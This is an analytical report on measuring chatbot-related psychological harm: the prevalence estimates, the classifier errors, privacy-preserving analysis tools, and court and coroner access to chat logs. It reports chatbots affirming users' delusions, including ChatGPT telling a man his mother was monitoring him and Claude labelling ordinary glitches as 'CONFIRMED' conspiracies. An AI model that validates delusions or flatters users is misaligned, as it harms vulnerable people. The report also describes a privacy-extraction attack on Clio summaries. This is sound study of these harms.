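Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week, 700 of them (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90% of those 700. It then flags 630 people correctly. The number it flags wrongly depends on the false-positive rate, the share of the other 999,300 users that it flags by mistake.

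| False-positive rate | People flagged wrongly | People flagged in total | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,993 | 10,623 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1,629 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 730 | 86% |

Even a system that wrongly flagged only one user in 1,000 would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

The announcement doesn't make clear whether OpenAI corrected its estimates for such errors. If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.07%, because that share includes the wrong flags, but most of the flags could still be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 500 of every 700 flags would be wrong, and the true prevalence would be about 0.02%. If the system made no false flags but missed half of the real cases, the true prevalence would be 0.14%. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show that the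 published figure could easily be more than three times the true prevalence, or only half of it.

People who write a lot are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then each week it will wrongly flag about 0.1% of users who send 100 messages. For M., who sent around 330 a week, the chance would be 0.33%. The counting method could therefore explain part of any link between heavy use and signs of illness.

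### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Anthropic has published much more about how it classified conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values. This category is broader than mental illness but includes cases in which a chatbot confirms a delusion.

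Researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk, including how vulnerable the user seemed.

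| Finding | Share of all conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

Some of these conversations resembled M.'s. In one group, Claude treated everyday events like technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

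The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude might have misled someone. Their "severe" category covers made-up information as well as delusions. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the distortion was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

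To test Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74.3% of the time and was within one level 96.3% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses would be within one level 62.5% of the time if all four levels were equally common.

The test also can't show how many of the 1,140 severe cases were false positives. The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases. In ordinary traffic, where fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe, a much larger share of the severe ratings could be wrong than in the test. To detect signs that a user had adopted a belief or acted on advice, the researchers adjusted their instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of examples.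 They argue that a system prone to false positives would have produced many obvious mistakes during their search for those examples, which is reasonable but doesn't give an error rate.

Some mistakes are visible in the results. One scale was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern it found was users who made Claude call them "Master".

The study also missed cases. In a separate test, the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations that the full system would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. It also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers thought Claude should not empower such users, so the count could have left out someone whose delusions had led them to plan an attack.

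Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and couldn't follow a user from one to the next. Each of M.'s 61 conversations might have received only a "mild" or "moderate" rating, even though together they showed M. becoming ill. The researchers say their results shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the kinds of people who give ratings may also have changed, and the researchers do not settle on a cause. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that searched for harm by looking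 at complaints would miss many of them.

### Does OpenAI's rate match the hospital rate?

Bergson and colleagues' hospital rate of 0.013% and OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania measure different things, so neither supports the other. Bergson and colleagues nevertheless write that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's figures.

| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be counted | Anyone who used ChatGPT | Patients receiving mental health care |
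| Period | One week | More than three years |
| What counted | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Psychosis that a chatbot had made worse |
| Who decided | An automated system reading messages | Two raters reading clinicians' notes |
| Chatbots covered | ChatGPT | Any, with ChatGPT named in 15 of 28 cases |

The hospital figure is close to OpenAI's share of messages but doesn't confirm it, because the hospital figure is a share of patients. OpenAI's share of users is a more natural comparison, and it is about five times higher.

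The paper also calls the 0.013% "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", but the percentage's denominator is all 215,712 patients who received mental health care.

Comparing the two rates on a weekly basis can give widely different results, depending on numbers that nobody has published. The hospital study covered about 176 weeks. If each of the 28 episodes lasted six weeks, about one patient would have been affected at any given time. One in 215,712 is 0.0005%, about 150 times lower than OpenAI's rate. But far fewer than 215,712 people would have been in care in any one week. If there were 10,000, the rate would be 0.01%.

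It would be surprising if the two rates matched. Psychosis is much more common among psychiatric patients than among the general public, so the same measurement should give a far higher rate in a hospital than among all ChatGPT users. But OpenAI's definition is much broader, and clinicians probably fail to record most chatbot use, which would both lower the hospital rate relative to OpenAI's. Nobody knows how large these differences are, so the hospital figure neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's.

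A better comparison would use the same people. A hospital could ask patients for permission to run OpenAI's detection system on their chats, then compare its flags with the clinicians' diagnoses. If the system failed to flag M., whose diagnosis is known, OpenAI would learn that the system had missed a case, which it can't discover from its logs alone.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Companies have several reasons not to have people read every conversation. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's main tool for studying usage, mentions that users send millions of messages each day and that some could distress reviewers. It adds that companies are reluctant to release usage data because competitors could learn from it.

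Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, uses language models to read conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how it works. The following steps show how it might process one of M.'s conversations.

1. A small model summarises what the user wants and leaves out names and other identifying details. For M., it might write, "The user wants confirmation that a work schedule contains hidden messages."
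2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster that contains too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence description. M.'s cluster might become "Users seeking confirmation of hidden messages in everyday events".
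5. Another model audits each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more is acceptable.

Analysts using Clio see a description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who use the tool have no access to the raw conversations. Clio can also answer a question with fixed options about each conversation, such as whether Claude disagreed with the user, and count the answers.

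The minimum size protects people with unusual problems, but it can hide rare harms. A harm that occurs in 0.076% of conversations would appear about 190 times in a sample of 250,000. If those 190 conversations fell into five or six types, most types would have fewer than 50 conversations and could disappear from the results.

Clio can exaggerate harm too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes give the most harmful interpretation of a conversation, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one. Researchers who want to count harm therefore need to let the model answer that nothing notable happened.

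### The CLIOPATRA test

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract private details from Clio's descriptions. They ran their own copy of the system on invented medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attack recovered the person's medical history from up to 65% of the medical chats, and its answers were almost always right. The automated privacy audit failed to detect major leaks.

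The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system, where it would be harder to succeed. Their attack worked on fewer chats when the dataset was larger, and a real target's conversation would first have to be in the sample. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations at random from 100 million (an invented total), there would be about a 14% chance of including at least one of M.'s 61. But a study that sampled only conversations about delusions, as a harm study might well do, would be much more likely to include M.

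Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results of three outside studies. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and they identified nobody. Anthropic thinks someone could plant conversations in a sample, but that doing so would be far too difficult for the likely reward, because it publishes a sample's dates only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. The Imperial team worked only from published results, so its failure to identify anyone doesn't settle how difficult it would be to plant conversations.

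Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the three *CLIOPATRA* researchers, also helped develop Urania, an alternative to Clio. He therefore has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check the attack's success rate.

### Differential privacy and Urania

Clio relies on language models following their instructions, so nobody can say exactly how much privacy it provides. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one record can change the published results, usually by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition:

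Pr[A(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here A is the procedure that produces the results, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0. If a description would have a 10% chance of appearing without M.'s conversation, it could have at most a 27% chance of appearing with it, since e is about 2.72. If ε were 0.1, the limit would be about 11%. Someone who saw the description could therefore learn very little about whether M.'s conversation was in the data, whatever else they knew about M. and however clever their attack.

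Urania applies the definition in four stages. First, it converts conversations into numbers, as Clio does, and finds cluster centres with a method that adds noise. Second, it adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small. Third, a language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, another model writes a description from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three stages that add noise.

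Reducing conversations to keywords removes most of what a harm investigator would want to know. M.'s conversations might become "work", "schedule", "sleep" and "messages", which a model could easily summarize as "Users ask for help managing shift work." That summary would omit the delusion, the chatbot's replies and whether the conversation got worse. Noise can also create a topic that nobody discussed, because an empty cluster that passes the size test by chance receives random keywords.

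The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. With ε at 1, the limit for all 61 of M.'s conversations together would be e^61, which is too high to protect M. A company would have to treat each user's whole history as a single record or use only a few conversations from each person.

Simple counts of users lose much less accuracy when noise is added to protect privacy. If each user counts once, noise with ε at 1 typically changes a total by about one person, and noise with ε at 0.1 by about ten. Neither would matter to an estimate of 560,000 users, which a detection system's mistakes could easily change by hundreds of thousands. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for a company to withhold such a count.

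### When a company measures its own harm

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to look for, how to define it and which results to publish. Both have reason to prefer low numbers, and OpenAI is defending lawsuits over the harms it measured. Publishing figures that were bound to bring bad headlines counts in their favour, but doesn't show that the figures are right.

OpenAI's claims of improvement need particular care. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic, but it did not give the starting rate. The fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new version met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time and the old one 27%. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not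 yet giving ideal responses. The old version therefore scored low partly because of how OpenAI chose the cases, as with the original replies in *DelusionEval*.

Outside clinicians also compared the models and judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings. If half of the replies were undesirable, their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

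Anthropic has allowed partly independent measurement of its logs. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, each chose questions to run through Clio on roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop them from publishing embarrassing findings. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, and says it did so only where the clusters described how users had got around its safeguards.

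None of the three studies was about psychosis or suicide. The outside researchers saw only clusters and counts, so they couldn't check whether Claude had classified the conversations correctly. They could test their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when run on real Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused the model to make errors. It acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

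### People who read private chats

Somebody has to read at least some conversations to measure a detection system's errors, and many users don't expect that. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes a 404 Media investigation into Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's saved memories, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI says that software removes personal information first, but acknowledges in its documentation that the software can miss some. OpenAI did not answer before publication when asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, and later pointed to a help page.

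Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who switch on a setting, and Google displays a notice that people review some saved Gemini chats. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, whether or not the recipient could identify them.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled users about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The conversations can be very personal. Nearly half of the ChatGPT users in the survey by Tran, Lu and colleagues had discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

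An audit of harm estimates would need far fewer conversations than the lawsuit describes. By reading about 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations, auditors could estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Missed cases are harder to find. In the example of a million users, the system misses 70 real cases among more than 998,000 people it doesn't flag. An auditor who read the chats of 1,000 of those people would have about a 7% chance of finding even one missed case. Auditors should instead concentrate on conversations that the system almost flagged, and test the system on chats from consenting patients whose diagnosis is known.

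| What an auditor would have to see | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The full definitions and classifier instructions, including past versions | Whether the rate fell because the company changed what it counted |
| A random sample of flagged conversations, without names | How many flags are wrong |
| Conversations that the system almost flagged, and chats from consenting patients | What kinds of cases the system misses |
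| The rules for excluding accounts and conversations | Whether the count leaves out children, business users or temporary chats |
| Weekly counts for each model version | Whether harm rose or fell when the company changed the model |
| A list of every analysis of the subject, published or not | Whether the company published only the reassuring results |

The auditors should choose the samples themselves, because a company could otherwise pick the conversations in which its system performed best. They should read the conversations inside the company's secure systems, under the same kinds of agreement that protect M.'s donated transcript. The company should tell users in advance that auditors may read their conversations. It should be able to request changes that protect users' privacy, but not to block the results. Companies can allow this voluntarily, and in some places the law may require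 them to give access to part of their logs.

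## Obtaining logs through courts and coroners

M. can export the conversations without going to court, but the export leaves out deleted chats, the hidden instructions that shaped the replies, and other users' conversations. If M. sued OpenAI, a judge could order the company to hand over any of this material it still had. Courts can also order the release of chats to people who never had access to the account, such as the family of someone the user killed.

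### From a lawyer's letter to a public filing

A chat usually passes through four steps in a US civil case before the public can read it.

| Step | What happens | Who can read the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | M.'s lawyer tells OpenAI to stop deleting relevant records, and a judge can order it to | Nobody new |
| Discovery | Each side requests relevant material from the other; if OpenAI refuses, a judge weighs the relevance of the chats against the burden and the loss of privacy | The other side's lawyers |
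| Protective order | A judge limits who may see the material and how they may use it | Lawyers, experts and anyone else the order allows |
| Filing | One side attaches the chat to a motion, and either side can ask the judge to seal it | Everyone, unless the judge agrees to seal it |

A company usually needs only a good reason to restrict what the other side's lawyers do with its records. The test for secrecy is much stricter once someone attaches those records to an important motion, because US courts then presume that the public may read them. In federal courts in California, a party that wants to seal such a filing normally has to give compelling reasons, backed by specific facts.

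M. could consent to OpenAI disclosing M.'s chats. The law is less clear when the user is dead or unwilling. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store communications may disclose. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that the Act probably covers chatbots and points out that it has no exception for civil subpoenas. The article advises lawyers to demand chats from the user instead, because someone who can log in and export a history controls it. In one earlier case, a judge made a litigant consent to the release of his stored emails.

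Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) treats whether the Act applies to chatbots as an open question. One reason for doubt is that users write to the company's own software, so the company may be the recipient of their messages rather than the carrier.

Police have a separate route to chat logs. Under OpenAI's policy for government requests, which took effect in January 2026, the company discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in a life-threatening emergency (OpenAI, 2025). The policy doesn't apply to people bringing civil lawsuits.

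Some chats stay private because they are part of someone's legal preparation. In June 2026 a New York judge cancelled a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records on this ground, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The same protection can cover tests that lawyers run. *From Prompt to Production* describes two copyright cases in which judges protected the lawyers' own prompts, except those the lawyers had relied on in their filings. If M.'s lawyer sent M.'s messages to ChatGPT 100 times and quoted the worst reply, the other 99 could stay secret, and readers of the complaint wouldn't know how unusual the quoted reply was.

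### The Adams case

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted hours of videos of his ChatGPT conversations on YouTube. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December. The estate says the company declined to provide Soelberg's full chat history.

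In the public chats, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he wasn't mentally ill and agreed that his mother was monitoring him, but the chats include no specific conversation about killing her or himself. They are good evidence that ChatGPT endorsed a delusion about Adams. The estate also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. The videos Soelberg chose to post can't establish that, because ChatGPT could have suggested it in another chat. The estate's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Courthouse News (*Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025) that he expected the logs to document in detail how AI had targeted people, but the estate was still asking for most of them.

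The estate's case slowed in February 2026, when the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with 11 others and paused them all. OpenAI had supported the grouping, while the estate and Adam Raine's father had opposed it. The pause barred discovery motions, although both sides still had to discuss unresolved requests in good faith. By early December, no reported ruling had settled whether the estate would get the full chat history.

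Soelberg's own estate may have a better chance of obtaining the chats, because it represents the account holder. It filed a separate federal lawsuit in December 2025, which Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the following April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). But even if Soelberg's estate obtains the chats, a protective order could prevent its lawyers from sharing them with the lawyers for Adams's estate.

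The two estates might also want different passages from the log. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes Seeborg's distinction between encouraging delusions in a way that caused Adams's death and encouraging them in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A complete log would let lawyers and experts examine both questions.

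### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York over its use of their work to train its models. They requested the chats of users who are not involved in the dispute.

The first argument was about whether OpenAI could delete chats. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep certain output that it would otherwise delete. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He reasoned that some users might want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Until the duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that autumn, someone who deleted a conversation about an illness could not count on OpenAI erasing it.

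The newspapers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to Anderson Kill, a law firm. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself instead of handing it over, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce all of it, with users' identifying details removed. In her view, OpenAI hadn't explained why users' privacy was at risk despite a protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI replied that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). In December, Wang refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

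OpenAI took its objections to Stein (OpenAI, 2025), who upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He relied on the limited size of the sample, the de-identification and the protective order as safeguards (Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, calls the decision a significant victory for the newspapers and authors.

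Stein also agreed with Wang that conversations containing none of the newspapers' text were relevant, because they might help OpenAI argue fair use, a defence that permits some copying. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein answered that those recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users gave OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed its right to store them (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

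A district judge overturns this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein might not have made the same order himself. His point about voluntary use is also limited, because people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot choose to tell the company, but few would expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the conversation. Removing names doesn't fully answer this objection, because the remaining details can identify people.

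In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. She told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

These samples could also help to measure psychological harm. Anthropic found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 20 million conversations would include about 15,000 such cases. But the protective order bars the lawyers from disclosing the data to researchers without permission.

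People suing over psychological harm could cite the ruling to request their own sample of conversations. M.'s lawyer and OpenAI might both want other users' chats to support their opposing claims about how often ChatGPT endorses delusions. A sample of 5,000 conversations about delusions would be far smaller than the newspapers' sample, but each conversation would probably be more sensitive.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

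On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. The company had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she opened another. Her chats may therefore help show what OpenAI knew, as well as what ChatGPT wrote.

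OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, finding that the company had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. The Canadian Press reports that she considered a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the conversations.

Corley allowed some narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, including of advice about weapons and explosives. She gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those passages under seal. She declined the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and Corley considered its responses to her a central issue in the lawsuits.

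OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act never covers chatbots, so a company could still succeed with a fuller argument. But if other judges agree with her, plaintiffs will find it easier to obtain the chats of users who can't consent.

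Corley set the release for 8 December. As of 6 December 2026 it had not yet happened.

### Who gains and who loses from publication

The best argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check what each side says about the chats. In the Raine case, both sides quoted excerpts from a history that readers couldn't see. In the Tumbler Ridge case, much of what the public knew came from magazine articles that relied partly on unnamed sources. A court filing has much better provenance, and readers can see how a reply fits into the conversation. Publication also matters because the parties may settle before the evidence comes out at trial.

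The main argument for secrecy is that nobody can reverse publication. People will copy the text within hours, so a judge who later decides that a passage should have stayed private can't recall it. Some people may also decide not to sue if they expect strangers to read everything they or a relative told a chatbot.

Dead users can't say whether they would have wanted their chats disclosed. Soelberg had posted many of his chats himself, which suggests he wanted people to see at least those. Most users leave no such evidence, and relatives may disagree about what the user would have wanted, or may want to protect themselves.

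Children mentioned in a chat have a strong claim to privacy, whether or not they wrote any of it. US federal rules require parties to replace a minor's name with initials in court filings, but classmates in a small town may still recognise the child from the events described. When a child's own conversation is the central evidence, hiding it could hide what the company did wrong. A judge could publish the chatbot's replies and summarise the child's most intimate messages, although readers would have to trust the summary.

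People outside the lawsuit are the easiest to overlook. Corley gave weight to the fact that, in more than a month, nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. That was a sensible response to OpenAI's vague reference to provincial law, but a friend Van Rootselaar had written about might not have known there was anything to object to. Before releasing chats, a court could have someone list the private individuals mentioned in them and remove names that don't matter to the case.

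Sometimes a court orders a company to hand over the chats of a user who isn't a party to the case. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an urgent order, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a court to keep a man from using his ChatGPT account. A judge later ordered OpenAI to give his chats to her lawyers. Her safety could justify that disclosure, but it wouldn't by itself justify publishing the chats.

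If M. sues, M.'s lawyer should ask for a protective order before handing anything over. M. could also ask to use a pseudonym, and the lawyer could file only the messages needed for the argument, leaving the rest with the two sides' experts.

### When the user has died

A family that may need a dead relative's chats as evidence should ask OpenAI only to stop the charges, not to delete the account, and have a lawyer send a preservation notice. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how to stop the charges or request deletion after a death, even without access to the user's email, but it doesn't offer relatives a copy of the conversations.

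In most US states, an executor can ask a company for a dead user's files. The company can usually withhold the contents of private communications unless the user had agreed to share them. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a private communication, for much the same reasons as under the Stored Communications Act.

### How coroners in England and Wales obtain data

A coroner in England and Wales investigates deaths that are violent, unnatural or unexplained. The coroner can demand evidence about how the person died, so a family may get answers without suing, although an inquest doesn't decide who is legally liable.

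When a child dies, the coroner can also get help from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), describes a two-step process.

The first step is to preserve the evidence. Since 30 September 2025, coroners investigating a child's death have been able to ask Ofcom to send a data preservation notice to an online service. The coroner provides the child's name and date of birth, the services that may be relevant, and any known email addresses or usernames. The family doesn't have to be certain which services the child used. Each service that receives a notice must keep the data it holds about the child for a year, and the coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time. A notice can't recover data that the child or the company has already deleted.

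In the second step, the coroner sends Ofcom a formal demand, and Ofcom uses its own powers to require the information from the service through a coroner information notice. Ofcom can ask what the child wrote and shared, what they saw, and how the service came to show it to them. It can also ask about a living person's use of the service if relevant to the death, for example in a case of bullying. Under the guidance, coroners should limit their requests to a certain period, let services leave out irrelevant personal information, and redact documents where necessary before sharing them with the family and others involved.

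The death of Jools Sweeney, aged 14, in April 2022 shows what can go wrong when data isn't preserved early. Doughty Street Chambers (2026) explains that a police officer asked TikTok for data, but the company refused to provide it without a court order. The officer couldn't get one because she wasn't investigating a serious enough crime. The final hearing of the original inquest took less than half an hour. In July 2026, after a long investigation by Jools's mother, Ellen Roome, the High Court ordered a new inquest. Several of its reasons, but not all, concerned his use of social media, and nobody yet knows what the data will show.

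### Jools' Law

Roome also campaigned for the amendment known as Jools' Law, section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It will require a senior coroner to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom will then send preservation notices, so families will no longer depend on a coroner thinking to ask for one. The initial retention period in these cases will be six months instead of a year, so a busy coroner could more easily miss the deadline for an extension.

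By July 2026 only one technical provision of section 247 was in force. Since 29 June it has let ministers' regulations on preservation notices refer to a document that changes over time, presumably so that the regulations can use an up-to-date list of services. The duty to notify Ofcom and the six-month period had not yet taken effect.

Notices will still fail if nobody can find the right account. Doughty Street Chambers warns that a child may have several accounts, even on one service, and that coroners' courts may struggle to examine large amounts of data. Adults can also easily misunderstand messages between young people. In a chatbot transcript, a coroner might also mistake role-play for a statement of intent.

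### How often coroners use these powers

Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) gives the number of requests up to 29 May 2026.

| Period | Requests to preserve data | Requests to obtain data |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2024 | Power not yet in force | 4 |
| 2025 | 26 (from 30 September) | 2 |
| January to 29 May 2026 | 93 | 7 |

Ofcom appears to count each service separately, so the 119 preservation requests probably concern far fewer than 119 children. The requests came from 18 coroners' districts, with 17 from Hertfordshire. Coroners made 44 requests in March 2026 and none in April or May. Ofcom doesn't explain the drop, but a change in how coroners used the system seems more likely than an absence of relevant deaths.

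Services responded to every request. But for the 13 requests to obtain data, Ofcom counts a partial answer as a response, so the figures don't show whether coroners got everything they wanted. Ofcom can also write a report to help with an investigation into the death of an adult or a child, but it had never issued one.

The first preservation notices date from October 2025. Unless coroners extended them, the services could delete that data from October 2026.

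### Whether chatbots are covered

These powers apply only to services that Ofcom regulates. The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and user-to-user services, on which users can encounter one another's content. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and a companion app on which users share their characters may count as a user-to-user service. A stand-alone chatbot that only talks privately with one person and does not search the web would generally fall outside those categories.

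Neither the Chief Coroner's guidance nor Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on preservation notices mentions chatbots. Ofcom's figures don't name the services involved, so they can't show whether a coroner has ever used a notice to preserve a child's chatbot conversations. A coroner who suspects that a chatbot played a part in a death should name it in the request anyway, and also write directly to the company in case Ofcom has no power over the company.

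If M. had died at 34 in England, a coroner could not have used the preservation notices, because they apply only when a child has died. The coroner could still have demanded the chats from OpenAI, but might have struggled to enforce the demand because the company is based abroad.

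## Giving regulators and vetted researchers access

Courts and coroners usually obtain chats one case at a time, after someone has been hurt. Some regulators can demand information from a chatbot company without a lawsuit or a death. In the EU, regulators can also make the company open its records to researchers it didn't choose. These researchers could find out how many users had conversations like M.'s, and how the chatbot usually replied.

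### ChatGPT's designation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it is a chatbot that can also search the web.

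OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but that figure counts only people who used the search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It can't be used as the denominator when calculating the rate of harm in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI has four months to comply, until January 2027. After that, it must assess its service's risks every year, including risks to users' mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where the service has its EU base.

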